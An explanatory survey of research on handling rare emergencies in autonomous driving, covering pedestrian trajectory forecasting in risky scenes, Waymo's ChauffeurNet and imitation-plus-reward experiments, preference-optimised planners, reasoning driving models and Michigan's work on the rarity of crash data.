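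Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, combined time-to-collision with other signs of risk, such as hard acceleration and unusual paths. They also asked what would have happened if a road user had kept going at the same speed, as a distracted driver might. If a driver slows early for a cyclist, the recording looks calm, but the scene gets a high risk score because the driver would have hit the cyclist at the original speed. This method finds some of the emergencies that drivers prevent too early for the log to show them.

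The researchers applied the score to about 170,000 Waymo scenes, held back the riskiest fifth and trained prediction models on part of the rest. These are the results for MTR, then the leading model on Waymo's public ranking:

| Measure | Ordinary scenes | Riskiest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error | 0.72 m | 0.74 m |
| Final displacement error | 1.59 m | 1.59 m |
| Collisions per predicted path | 0.044 | 0.100 |
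| Collisions per recorded path | 0.005 | 0.017 |

The distance errors barely changed, but predicted paths collided with other road users more than twice as often. The collision rate also doubled in a second model. When the researchers split the scenes at random instead, the rate stayed level, so the increase comes from the kind of scene.

Some of the increase comes from tighter traffic, since the recorded paths also overlap more often in the risky scenes. Subtracting the recorded paths' overlap rate leaves 0.039 in ordinary scenes and 0.083 in risky ones, still about double. The distance errors make the model look more accurate than it is, because they count only the best of its several candidate paths.

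The figures average over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't show how well the model predicts people on foot. A fifth of all scenes is also far too many for all of them to be emergencies. The test shows that forecasts get worse as scenes get riskier, but not how accurate they are in the few seconds before a crash.

Stoler and colleagues then tried to improve the model by giving risky scenes more weight in training and rewarding the model for preferring candidate paths that did not hit anyone. The collision rate in risky scenes fell from 0.100 to 0.086, but the average distance error rose from 0.74 to 0.89 metres. The reward also teaches the model to predict that people will escape. That prediction is usually right in recordings where nearly everybody does, but it is too optimistic when a pedestrian is about to walk into the car's path without looking.

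More recent studies have dealt more closely with either pedestrians or crashes, but not both. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, used drone recordings of pedestrians at one junction in Aachen, Germany. They counted how often a forecast was off by more than a metre, a tolerance they chose. They changed the training loss to penalise large errors more heavily, and added time-to-collision and the location of crossings as inputs. Together, these changes cut the number of final positions that were more than a metre off by about a quarter. For forecasts 2.4 seconds ahead, the final position was off by an average of 0.49 metres. The changes reduced the errors most likely to matter, but the count includes every encounter at the junction, not just the dangerous ones.

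*Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (2025) used real crashes, all rear-end collisions on highways. It reports an average error of 0.009 metres and a final error of 1.159 metres. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the final error alone would push the average above 0.009 metres unless each path had at least 129 points and almost no error at any point but the last. Even if the figures are correct, cars following each other in a lane are a poor basis for predicting how a person on foot will move.

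### People who freeze, run back or flee

A pedestrian in front of a fast-approaching car can stop, carry on, run or turn back. Ordinary walking gives little indication of which they will do, because speed and direction on a quiet pavement depend mostly on where the person is going. Their reaction in an emergency depends on when they notice the car, how fast they think it is coming and whether fear makes them act or freeze, and two people who walk at the same pace can differ on all of these.

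Li and colleagues describe how some drivers brake hard when an obstacle suddenly appears, others swerve and others do nothing. Pedestrians probably vary at least as much, but we can't estimate from recordings of calm crowds how many would freeze or run back.

More recordings of the same kind would not help much. *Crowdflow*, from Eindhoven University of Technology, draws on about 250,000 paths recorded almost around the clock for a year on one landing in a university building. The 20,000 paths in this data set are of people walking alone and undisturbed. They are excellent for studying how people normally walk, but they include no encounters with cars.

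Staged crowd experiments add some of the data that street recordings lack. Amirian and colleagues include two runs of an experiment called Bottleneck, in which 170 and 309 people walked through a mock corridor, each run lasting little more than a minute. The crowd was much denser than on the filmed streets, so people slowed down and took less direct paths. A car near a stadium exit could meet a crowd like that, and a model trained only on ETH would have had no similar examples to learn from.

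But the volunteers in an evacuation exercise know that there is no fire, and organisers cannot frighten them into believing there is one. These exercises therefore measure how people move through a narrow space much better than how they act when they think they are about to die. People leaving a building also usually have an exit to aim for, while a pedestrian caught in the road may have half a second to choose between going forwards and going back.

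Some experiments do involve vehicles. Amirian and colleagues list a set of 340 pedestrian paths, filmed by drone, from controlled tests of how people and a car move around each other. These paths can show how people give way to a car that is driving safely. They can't show who freezes when a car comes at them dangerously fast, because no responsible researcher would run that test on volunteers.

### What a planner does with a wrong forecast

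A car is travelling at 14 metres per second when a pedestrian 28 metres ahead walks into its path at 1.5 metres per second. The path is two metres wide, so if she keeps walking she will be clear in 1.3 seconds. The car will take two seconds to reach that point, so the planner does not brake.

After half a second she notices the car and freezes. The car is now 21 metres away and can stop in about 12 metres by braking at 8 metres per second squared, which leaves it roughly 0.6 seconds to react. If it goes on expecting her to move for another full second, only seven metres remain and it hits her at about 33 km/h. In this case the constant-velocity formula has an advantage, because as soon as two successive positions are the same, it predicts that she will stay where she is. A trained model that has seen many people hesitate and then walk on could take longer to change its forecast. (Neither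 can forecast the path of someone the sensors have not yet detected, such as the child who ran out in front of a Waymo car in Santa Monica in 2026.)

The opposite error makes the car brake unnecessarily. A man walks towards the kerb at 1.4 metres per second and intends to stop there. When he is two metres away, a constant-velocity forecast puts him in the road 1.4 seconds later. A car that brakes hard for everyone like him will jolt its passengers and may cause the driver behind to hit it.

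*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) measures a related kind of false alarm for cars. None of the recorded lane changes in its test data ended in a crash, so any predicted path that hit another vehicle's recorded path was a false crash. Small forecast errors were enough to cause false crashes, which would make the traffic look more dangerous than it was.

Developers have to set the probability at which the car brakes. If it brakes hard whenever there is a 2% chance that someone will step out, it will rarely brake too late, but it will often put its passengers and the people behind it at some risk. If it waits until the chance is 20%, more of the risk falls on pedestrians.

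A wrong forecast can also make a car violate a deliberately chosen principle. In the earlier example, braking gave the pedestrian and the passenger an expected harm of 0.2 each, and swerving gave the pedestrian 0.3 and the passenger none. Suppose the 0.3 came from a 50% probability of hitting her, multiplied by a severity of 0.6. If people in her position often run back, and the true probability is 80%, swerving carries an expected harm of 0.48. A car with a rule to minimise total harm would swerve because of the forecast, although the rule requires braking, which has a total of 0.4. A car with a rule to protect the person harmed most would brake with either probability.

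## Two Waymo experiments that went beyond copying drivers

A car can forecast a pedestrian's path perfectly and still hit her if its driving policy responds badly. Policies that copy good drivers are weak in such situations because good drivers seldom get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Researchers at Waymo tried to address this weakness in two experiments. In the first, they altered recordings to create collisions and penalised the network for them. In the second, they combined imitation with a reward.

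### Sixty days of expert driving

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried to train a policy by imitation that was robust enough to drive a real car. They had about 60 days of continuous expert driving, which they count as 30 million examples in one part of the paper and 26 million in another. They left out highways and long stops.

ChauffeurNet works from overhead drawings of the scene rather than camera images. A separate perception system produces the drawings, which cover 80 by 80 metres and show the lanes, the traffic lights, the speed limit, the planned route, the car's own recent path, and a box for every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The network returns ten future positions, a fifth of a second apart, so it plans two seconds ahead. Because the input is drawn, the researchers could redraw a scene with the car in a different place, which would be much harder with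 camera footage.

In simulation, behaviour cloning was enough for simple situations such as following a lane and stopping at stop signs and red lights. But when the researchers put a parked car at the side of a two-way street, the cloned policy got past it in only 4 of 20 attempts, hit it in 10 and got stuck behind it in the other 6.

### How small errors add up

Once the cloned policy was driving, its own small errors caused distribution shift. A bound proved by the computer scientists Ross and Bagnell, which Kieto restates, shows how far this can go:

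J(π) ≤ J(π*) + O(T²ε)

J(π) is the expected penalty for the learned policy's driving, for example the number of steps at which it makes a mistake, and J(π*) is the same for the expert. T is the number of steps, and ε is the policy's error rate per step in situations the expert visited. The O means "at most some fixed multiple of".

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps (five seconds at 20 decisions a second), a policy whose mistakes never lasted beyond one step would make 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, wrong moves on average. In the worst case, though, the first mistake takes the car somewhere the recordings do not cover, and every later step goes wrong too. A mistake at the first step then spoils 100 steps, a mistake at the second spoils 99, and so on:

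0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 0.001 × 5,050 ≈ 5

That is 50 times as many wrong moves. (T²ε is 10 here, but big-O notation ignores the factor of two.) Over 200 steps the total rises to about 20, because it grows with the square of the drive's length.

Real policies usually do better than this, since a car that drifts slightly off course often drifts back. If the policy could recover from each mistake within three steps, it would make only about 0.3 wrong moves in 100 steps. Recovery is therefore worth teaching, but experts who stay in the middle of the lane do not demonstrate it, and an emergency leaves little time for it.

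### The right action for the wrong reason

A policy can also match the recorded action by relying on the wrong cue, a problem researchers call causal confusion. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. During most of a recorded stop, the car's recent path already shows it slowing down, so a network can predict further slowing without using the sign. It does well in an open-loop test, where the human driver always starts the braking. When the network drives, no human starts the braking, so the car runs the stop sign.

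To fix this, the researchers deleted the car's past path from half of the training examples, so the network had to find other cues. They then tested the final version in 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them. For instance, it no longer stopped when the sign was removed.

This is good evidence for stop signs and stopped cars, where the researchers knew which cause to remove. The cause of an emergency manoeuvre is often harder to identify. If a driver brakes beside a parked bus because she has seen a child's feet underneath it, the drawing contains the bus but not the feet, and a network could learn to brake beside buses. *Learning to Drive*, Waymo's own account of the project, says more broadly that deep learning finds correlations and arguably cannot work out causes from them unless it can test alternatives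 in simulation. Waymo concludes that more demonstrations are not enough without knowing what the expert was reacting to.

### Making collisions out of safe driving

Waymo did not want its drivers to nearly crash or climb kerbs just to produce training data, so Bansal and colleagues created such cases by changing the recordings. They kept the start and end of a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the result. The second half of the new path shows how to get back to the original. They threw out curves that were too sharp to drive but kept those that hit something or left the road. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network would not learn to weave.

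If the network simply copied an altered path into a parked car, it would learn to hit parked cars. The researchers therefore added further terms to the training loss, including one for collisions:

collision loss = (1 / number of pixels) × sum over all pixels of (B × Obj)

B is the probability that the car will cover a given pixel, and Obj is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. A similar term penalises any part of the car that leaves the road, and another penalises straying from the target path, whatever the car's speed. The recordings contained no real collisions, so if the network had stayed close to them, the collision term would soon have had almost no overlap to penalise. The altered paths kept that term useful throughout training.

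The last technique, imitation dropout, ignored the imitation terms for a randomly chosen half of the training examples and used only the other terms. This reduced the conflict between the two sets of terms in examples where the path to be copied was a bad one.

The collision term measures the area of overlap in pixels 20 centimetres wide. A pedestrian who takes up half a metre by half a metre covers about 6 pixels, while an overlap 20 centimetres deep along four metres of a parked car covers 20. In any one time step, driving right over the pedestrian therefore adds less than a third as much to the loss as damaging the car. If a network trained on this term alone could not avoid both, hitting the pedestrian would give the lower loss. The researchers were trying to prevent both kinds of collision, and nothing suggests that they meant to rank them.

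### What each ingredient contributed

The researchers compared five versions in closed-loop simulation. Each percentage comes from 20 scenes, so five points are a single scene.

| Version | Passes parked car | Hits parked car | Recovers from a bad starting position | Slows for a slow car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| With altered paths | 55% | 45% | 50% | 95% |
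| With altered paths and extra losses | 40% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | 55% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with imitation dropout instead | 90% | 10% | 100% | 85% |

Altered paths alone taught the network to recover in half the scenes. Adding the extra losses did not reduce collisions with the parked car. The large improvement came only with imitation dropout, when the network no longer had to copy the path in every example. The remaining collisions are hard to judge because some scenes started too fast for the vehicle to steer around the car in time.

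The final version was worse at following a slow car than versions that were two-thirds finished. In the two scenes with the greatest difference in speed, it tried to get around the car ahead and grazed the left edge of the road. With only 20 scenes, this could partly be chance, but avoiding one danger by moving towards another matters in an emergency.

Bansal and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples. The imitation-only version predicted the experts' paths more accurately than the final version but drove far worse, so a developer who chose between them by prediction error would have picked the wrong one.

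The researchers then used the final version to plan the driving of a Chrysler Pacifica minivan on Waymo's private test track. The minivan followed a curved lane, stopped at stop signs and made turns. These drives showed that the network's plans worked in a real car, but they did not test an emergency. Waymo's cars on public roads used a planner that combined machine learning with explicit reasoning, and the company called the bar for replacing it "incredibly high".

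### Adding a reward

ChauffeurNet was trained on altered recordings, but not by trial and error. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) added trial-and-error training. Its data came from more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments.

To find the difficult segments, the researchers had Waymo's internal planner drive recorded segments again in simulation. People labelled about 86,000 of the results, of which 5,600 were collisions or near misses. A network trained on these labels then ranked four million other segments by how likely the planner was to have a collision or near miss. The hardest 1% are therefore the segments most likely to trouble that planner, though the human driver in the recording may have handled them without difficulty.

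The policy learned to maximise a sum of two parts:

expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded actions

The first part is reinforcement learning, the second is imitation, and λ sets the balance between them. Both parts guide the policy in scenes similar to many in the recordings, but in rarer scenes the policy is guided mainly by the reward. A reward's weight falls by 8% with each step into the future, so a collision ten steps away has 0.43 times the weight of one now.

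The reward itself is simple. With distances in metres, it adds two penalties:

collision penalty = min(distance to the nearest vehicle − 1, 0)

off-road penalty = −1 − distance beyond the road edge, limited to between −2 and 0

The distance beyond the edge is negative while the car is on the road. The penalty is 0 for passing a parked car with a metre to spare, 0.6 for passing it at 40 centimetres, and 1 for touching it. For road position, the penalty is 0.5 when the car is half a metre inside the edge and 2 when it is one metre past the edge. These graded penalties led to fewer failures than a flat penalty of 1 for a collision or road departure, presumably because they give the policy a signal before anything goes wrong.

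### Better on hard scenes, no better on ordinary ones

Lu and colleagues compared their method with behaviour cloning, with training on the reward alone, and with closed-loop imitation, in which the policy drives in simulation during training and learns to get into the same situations as the experts. All four did best when trained on the hardest 10% of segments. For the policies trained this way, the table gives the share of segments in which each one hit something or left the road, and how far it drove on the full set compared with the human driver.

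| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest 1% of scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation, with roughly 31 failures against 51 in about 1,200 segments. On the full set, closed-loop imitation did slightly better, with a failure rate of 2.45% against 2.81%. Results varied by about 0.3 percentage points between training runs, so this small lead may be chance, but the gap on the hardest scenes is larger than that variation.

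The combined policy also drove about 12% less far than the human drivers. Driving less far gives a car fewer chances to hit something, so some of the policy's advantage may come from driving slowly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reward-only policy made even less progress and failed more often. Adding a small reward for progress made the policy drive further without making it much less safe, but a large reward made it worse.

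Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each policy by type:

| Type of failure | Closed-loop imitation | Imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something at the side | 16 | 8 |
| Left the road | 8 | 2 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 2 | 1 |
| Moved into a wrong lane and collided | 0 | 7 |
| Hit by a vehicle that was following its recording | 6 | 15 |

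Scrapes and road departures, the mistakes that the reward penalises directly, made up a smaller share of the combined policy's failures. Wrong-lane collisions appeared only with the combined policy, whose reward does not cover lanes or traffic rules.

The last row arises because other road users in the simulation repeat what they did in the recording and do not react to the policy. If the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind can drive into it, so the test counts some sensible braking as failure. The simulation can also hide danger, because a pedestrian who jumped back from the human-driven car will jump back again whatever the policy does. The researchers used ten-second segments partly to keep the simulated car from drifting too far from the recording, but such short segments also give errors little time to build up. The results are good evidence that a reward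 helps in difficult traffic, but weaker evidence about how people and cars would respond to an unusual emergency manoeuvre.

### What the reward leaves out

The collision penalty is 1 per step whether the vehicle touches another car at walking pace or hits it at 50 km/h. The formula therefore doesn't reward a policy that can't avoid a collision for making the impact gentler, although the policy may have learned to brake from the recordings.

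The formula also does not distinguish between the people who might be hurt, and it gives a pedestrian no more weight than a parked van. Lu and colleagues define the distance as the distance to the nearest "other vehicles", which would leave pedestrians out. But they also say that the one-metre margin keeps the car away from "nearby objects", and in one of their examples the combined policy leaves room for a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, where closed-loop imitation hits him. So the reward may have covered pedestrians, or the policy may have learned to avoid them by imitation.

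The reward nevertheless ranks bad outcomes. Suppose a car is about to hit a stopped car in front, and the only way out is over the kerb onto an empty pavement. The penalty per step is 1 for contact and 2 for being a metre off the road, so if both last equally long, the policy scores better by crashing. The researchers chose these penalties to produce safe driving in general, and they work well for that, but here they favour the crash that could injure someone.

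Engineers could change this by multiplying the collision penalty by an estimate of injury. At a severity of 0.6 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for the occupants of a stopped car, hitting her would cost six times as much, so the policy would try harder to protect her. (Researchers in Munich wrote a principle for distributing harm into a planner in 2023.)

### Preferring a safer path to a more human one

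Later work still combines imitation with a safety score but uses the combination differently in training. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a flaw in ordinary imitation losses, which penalise a planned path equally whether it stops two metres short of where the human stopped or two metres beyond. When the car ahead brakes sharply, stopping short is harmless, but stopping two metres beyond may end in a crash.

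Their policy chooses among 8,192 ready-made paths. A simulator gives each path a score between 0 and 1:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first two terms multiply everything else, so a path that scores 0 on either gets 0 overall. A safe path with a progress score of 0.8 and full marks for the rest gets 11/12, or 0.92. An emergency stop that lowers progress to 0.2 and comfort to 0 still gets 0.5, much more than the 0 for hitting someone. Only at-fault collisions count, and the simulator's rules determine which those are.

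Shang and colleagues first trained the policy on a blend of this score and similarity to the human path. They then used direct preference optimisation, a method that developers also use to train chatbots. It works on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred path was the one with the best blended score. The rejected path was the one closest to the human's among those with a safety score below 0.3, so the policy learned to tell apart paths that looked human and differed in safety. The loss for a pair is:

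loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(change in probability of the preferred path) − ln(change in probability of the rejected path)])

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is 0.1, and each change is the new probability divided by the old one. Before training, the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

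On NAVSIM, a test built from real sensor recordings, a version trained only by imitation scored 82.5 out of 100. Blended training raised the score to 88.8, and the preference stage raised it to 90.0. Human drivers scored 94.8. Most of the improvement over imitation came from staying on the road, for which the sub-score rose from 91.2 to 98.1. The sub-score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 97.6 to 98.5. A version trained on the safety score without imitation got only 95.3 for collisions, which matches what Lu and colleagues found when they used the reward alone.

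NAVSIM checks four seconds of driving and its traffic does not react, so it does not test rare emergencies. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation with 220 short routes, the policy completed 30.6% of the routes in time and without a violation, against 30.0% for the best older system in the comparison. The preferences in this method also come from a formula rather than from people choosing between two paths, and the researchers warn that a fixed, weighted score cannot capture every risk.

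### Giving hard braking more weight

A simpler approach is to give rare moments more weight in the imitation loss. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tried this at the chipmaker Qualcomm in *RedLight-VLA*. Hard braking made up about 1.5% of their frames. They gave frames with strong braking or acceleration a weight of up to 15 and ordinary frames a weight of 1. If every hard-braking frame got the maximum and every other frame stayed at 1, the hard-braking frames' share of the total weight would rise from 1.5% to about 19%.

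The researchers also trained the network to output the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the stop line. With this training and the extra weight on braking, the planned path crossed the line when the human driver had stayed behind it in 6.8% of red-light cases, down from 7.3%. The share of false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The network with only the traffic-light training also reached 6.8% at red lights, so the extra weight on braking does not explain that improvement. The extra weight may have helped more generally, since the combined version's average error over five seconds fell from 0.98 to 0.86 metres in scenes near traffic lights where the human driver was about to slow down.

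These gains are modest and come from an open-loop test, and the researchers give no margins of error. Their threshold for hard braking is only 3 metres per second squared, well below the 5 that regulators use for an imminent collision, so many of the frames probably show a firm stop at a junction. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge the main limit, which is that giving other examples more weight cannot produce a behaviour missing from the logs. Where the logs do contain an emergency, a higher weight makes the policy copy the driver's reaction more closely, whether that reaction was good or bad.

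### Models that put their reasons into words

Qualcomm's system is a vision-language-action model, which builds on a language model but takes in images and produces a path. Some newer models of this type also write out a reason before choosing the path. Developers hope that general knowledge from text and images will help in situations that driving logs hardly cover.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes such a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model receives video from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and then plans about six seconds of driving. For the pedestrian between the parked cars, the explanation might be that the car is braking because someone has stepped into its lane. NVIDIA's researchers trained the model on explanations that link something visible in the scene to a specific decision. They criticise earlier collections of explanations for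 vague advice to be careful and for irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some explanations in those collections also mention events from later in the video, which the driver could not have known about, and this can also create causal confusion.

After this imitation stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for good explanations and for paths that matched them. In difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that only planned paths. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA made these measurements itself, but they cover how the model drove in simulation, so they are stronger evidence than a fluent explanation.

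Sudhakar and colleagues trained the same model on their own data and got a less clear result. Near traffic lights, its average error over three seconds was 0.282 metres, against 0.274 for their plain baseline. Elsewhere it was slightly better, at 0.263 against 0.268. The advantage of reasoning in words therefore did not show up on every measure. However, this was again an open-loop comparison, and ChauffeurNet showed that a policy with a smaller error can drive worse.

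Reasoning also takes time. In NVIDIA's road tests the model needed 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. That is fast enough to be useful in an emergency, but later models are larger. Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA (2026) released in January, has 10 billion parameters, and the company intends developers to derive smaller models from it for use in the car. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, its successor has 32 billion parameters and comes with a simulator for closed-loop reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about fitting such models into a vehicle. A developer who derives a smaller model would have to test it separately on rare scenes.

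A written reason could help engineers and investigators see why a car swerved, if it reflects what determined the path. The reinforcement learning stage improved the match between explanations and paths by 37% and the quality of the explanations by 45%, though another AI model graded the quality. Neither figure measures whether the reason is morally acceptable. The training explanations account for what the recorded driver did, so if a driver swerved towards a cyclist to avoid a van, the matching explanation is that the driver was avoiding the van. A model trained on this example learns to make the same choice and to justify it the same way.

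## The University of Michigan's work on rare events

Giving rare moments more weight helps only if the logs contain some. By a rough estimate, even a very large collection holds few crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the average human crash rate at 3 per million miles, based on five years of Michigan crash data. At that rate, the 5.6 million miles of manual driving in Waymo's scaling study would contain about 17 crashes. Each recorded segment yields about nine training examples, so the crashes would appear in roughly 150 of the study's 541 million examples, or one in 3.6 million.

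This is an estimate based on average drivers, not a count from Waymo's logs, and the true number is probably lower. The average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone, whereas Waymo's safety drivers are professionals whose job is to pay attention. Other factors would raise the number. City streets tend to have more crashes per mile than freeways, minor bumps often go officially unrecorded, and a test car's sensors also pick up collisions between other people. But even ten times as many crashes would mean only one example in 360,000.

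### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) explain why such a small share is a problem for training. Henry Liu directs Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles, and Shuo Feng worked with him before moving to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dangerous events are so rare, and can arise in so many ways, that most driving data contain very little information about them.

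Training changes a network's adjustable numbers in the direction that improves its score. That direction is called the gradient. Calculating it from all the data at once would take too long, so at each step the training procedure draws a batch of n examples and averages their individual gradients:

estimated gradient = (1/n) × (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ)

Yᵢ is the adjustment that example i contributes to the network's parameters. If one example in 3.6 million contains a crash and a batch has 1,000 examples, about one batch in 3,600 contains a crash. In all the others, the adjustments come only from driving without a crash.

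Liu and Feng split the data into normal events and critical events. They then define a second estimate, which sets the push from every normal example to zero:

critical-only estimate = (1/n) × (sum of Yᵢ over the critical examples)

They compare the variance of the two estimates, a measure of how much each one jumps around from batch to batch. If p is the share of critical examples, they define rarity as r = −log₁₀ p, so one critical example in 100 gives a rarity of 2 and one in a million gives 6. Their theorem has two conditions: the pushes from normal examples cancel out on average, and the average squared push is the same for normal and critical examples. Both estimates are then correct on average, and

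variance of the ordinary estimate ≥ 10ʳ × variance of the critical-only estimate

Suppose one example in 100 is critical and pushes some number in the network by +1, while normal examples push it by +1 or −1 equally often. The true average push is 0.01. The variance per example is 0.9999 for the ordinary estimate and 0.0099 for the critical-only one, a ratio of 101, just above the theorem's minimum of 10². With 10,000 examples, the typical error is 0.01 for the ordinary estimate, as large as the average push itself, and 0.001 for the critical-only estimate.

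Liu and Feng prove this by writing each variance as the average square minus the square of the average. The averages are equal, and setting the normal pushes to zero reduces the average square to p times its former value. The new variance is therefore at most p times the original.

For the 150 crash examples, r is about 6.6. The ordinary variance would be at least 3.6 million times the critical-only variance, and the typical error about 1,900 times as large.

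Liu and Feng conclude that the ordinary variance grows exponentially with rarity, provided that the critical-only variance does not shrink exponentially. In the example above, it does. When one example in 1,000 is critical, the ordinary variance is still about 1, but the critical-only variance has dropped to about 0.001, so the ratio between them grows without any increase in the ordinary variance. Rare events are still much harder to learn, because the average push has also dropped, from 0.01 to 0.001. To detect it equally well, ordinary training needs 100 times as many examples as before, and the critical-only estimate needs ten times as many.

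### When ordinary driving has nothing to teach

The theorem works best for Liu and Feng's own example, a simulated test in which a network controls the other cars and learns to create trouble for the vehicle under test. The network learns nothing useful from a minute when it cannot cause a conflict, so the normal examples can cancel out as the theorem requires.

A driving policy can learn a lot from the same minute. It needs ordinary examples to learn to stay in its lane, keep its distance and stop at red lights. Drivers also prevent emergencies during ordinary moments, for example by slowing down beside a row of parked cars before anyone steps out. A policy trained only on the critical moments might learn to brake for a pedestrian without learning to approach slowly enough to stop in time.

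The condition becomes more plausible once a policy has learned ordinary driving well. The updates from ordinary examples then roughly cancel out, because otherwise training would still be changing how the policy drives in ordinary situations. But they cancel only while the network's weights stay about the same. If critical examples change the weights, ordinary driving can get worse, and the ordinary examples start to matter again.

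The assumption about equal squared pushes has the opposite problem. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the start of training, when the network's numbers are usually random. Later, a policy is likely to make larger errors on events it has seldom seen, so those examples push harder. In the case above, if each critical example pushed by 10 instead of 1, the ratio of the variances would fall from 101 to 2. Liu and Feng say that their conditions keep the theory clean and need not hold strictly in practice. That is reasonable for the general argument, but it means the factor of 3.6 million is only illustrative.

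Liu and Feng acknowledge that separating critical events from normal ones is also difficult. A threshold based on time-to-collision would mark a moment as critical when a child is in front of the car, but probably not two seconds earlier, when her ball rolled into the road. A policy needs that earlier moment to learn to slow down in time.

Even a perfect split would not change the training objective, including how it ranks a collision with a pedestrian against one with a wall.

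### Why a safer vehicle has less to learn from

Suppose an automated fleet crashes three times per million miles, and its developers use each crash to improve the policy. If they cut the crash rate by 90%, the fleet has to drive ten million miles to record three more crashes. The rarity r rises by 1 with every tenfold drop in the crash rate, so the remaining faults become harder to find and correct.

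This applies most directly to companies that learn from their own driverless logs. A developer can still learn from the crashes of human drivers, who crash as often as before, but their mistakes may differ from the ones the policy still makes.

Testing has the same problem. A fleet would have to drive about a million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below 3 per million miles. Showing that the rate is below a tenth of that would take about ten million crash-free miles.

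Liu and Feng see three ways to make progress, which developers can combine. One is to collect or generate more rare events and make better use of them. Another is to build models that rely more on general knowledge, as people do when they learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training. The third is to prevent dangerous situations, for example with formal safety rules or roadside sensors that cover areas around corners. The second approach can involve language models, which sometimes produce false information, and in the third, data from additional sensors can arrive too late to help in an emergency. Companies collect rare scenes from their fleets, but the Michigan researchers have mostly generated theirs in simulation.

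### Training the surrounding traffic to cause trouble

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the critical-only idea to testing. They trained the simulated cars around a test vehicle to challenge it when it was most vulnerable.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each simulated drive is a long chain of situations and actions. A ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second has 6,000 steps, of which perhaps 30 are dangerous. Dense reinforcement learning removes the other 5,970 and connects the dangerous steps directly to one another, so a crash is no longer thousands of steps away from the decision that led to it. The method keeps events such as a driver running a red light (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

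Traffic that attacks a vehicle will cause far more crashes than real traffic, so the researchers correct the count with importance sampling, which weights each event by its real probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose drivers cut in dangerously in one of 10,000 encounters, and the test raises this to one in ten. In 1,000 encounters, the vehicle meets 100 such drivers and crashes 20 times. Each crash counts as 1/10,000 divided by 1/10, or 0.001. The corrected total is 0.02 crashes per 1,000 encounters, or one in 50,000, so a test in normal traffic would need about 50,000 encounters to produce one crash.

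Feng and colleagues report that their test traffic made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. The lower figure matches the 99.9% reduction in test miles that the university often mentions. They also tried the method with a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic.

This is a strong result for testing, and the task closely fits the conditions of the theorem. But only the surrounding cars learned, so the result does not show that the same method produces a safer driver. The corrected crash rate is also accurate only if the estimate of how often real drivers do something dangerous is accurate. If they cut in once in 5,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000, the true crash rate in the example is twice as high.

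### A simulated roundabout with realistic crashes

To get those probabilities right, a simulator has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their normal driving. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) describes a simulator, NeuralNDE, that did this for one roundabout. The simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The researchers also compared the types and severity of the simulated crashes with those in police reports from 2016 to 2020.

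The match is impressive because models that imitate traffic often produce too many collisions, as in the SafeShift experiments.

The real roundabout's crash rate works out to about 195 per million miles driven in it, about 65 times the Michigan average. A developer could therefore record many more crashes at a few difficult places than over the same number of miles chosen at random, but a policy trained on those recordings would mostly learn about roundabouts.

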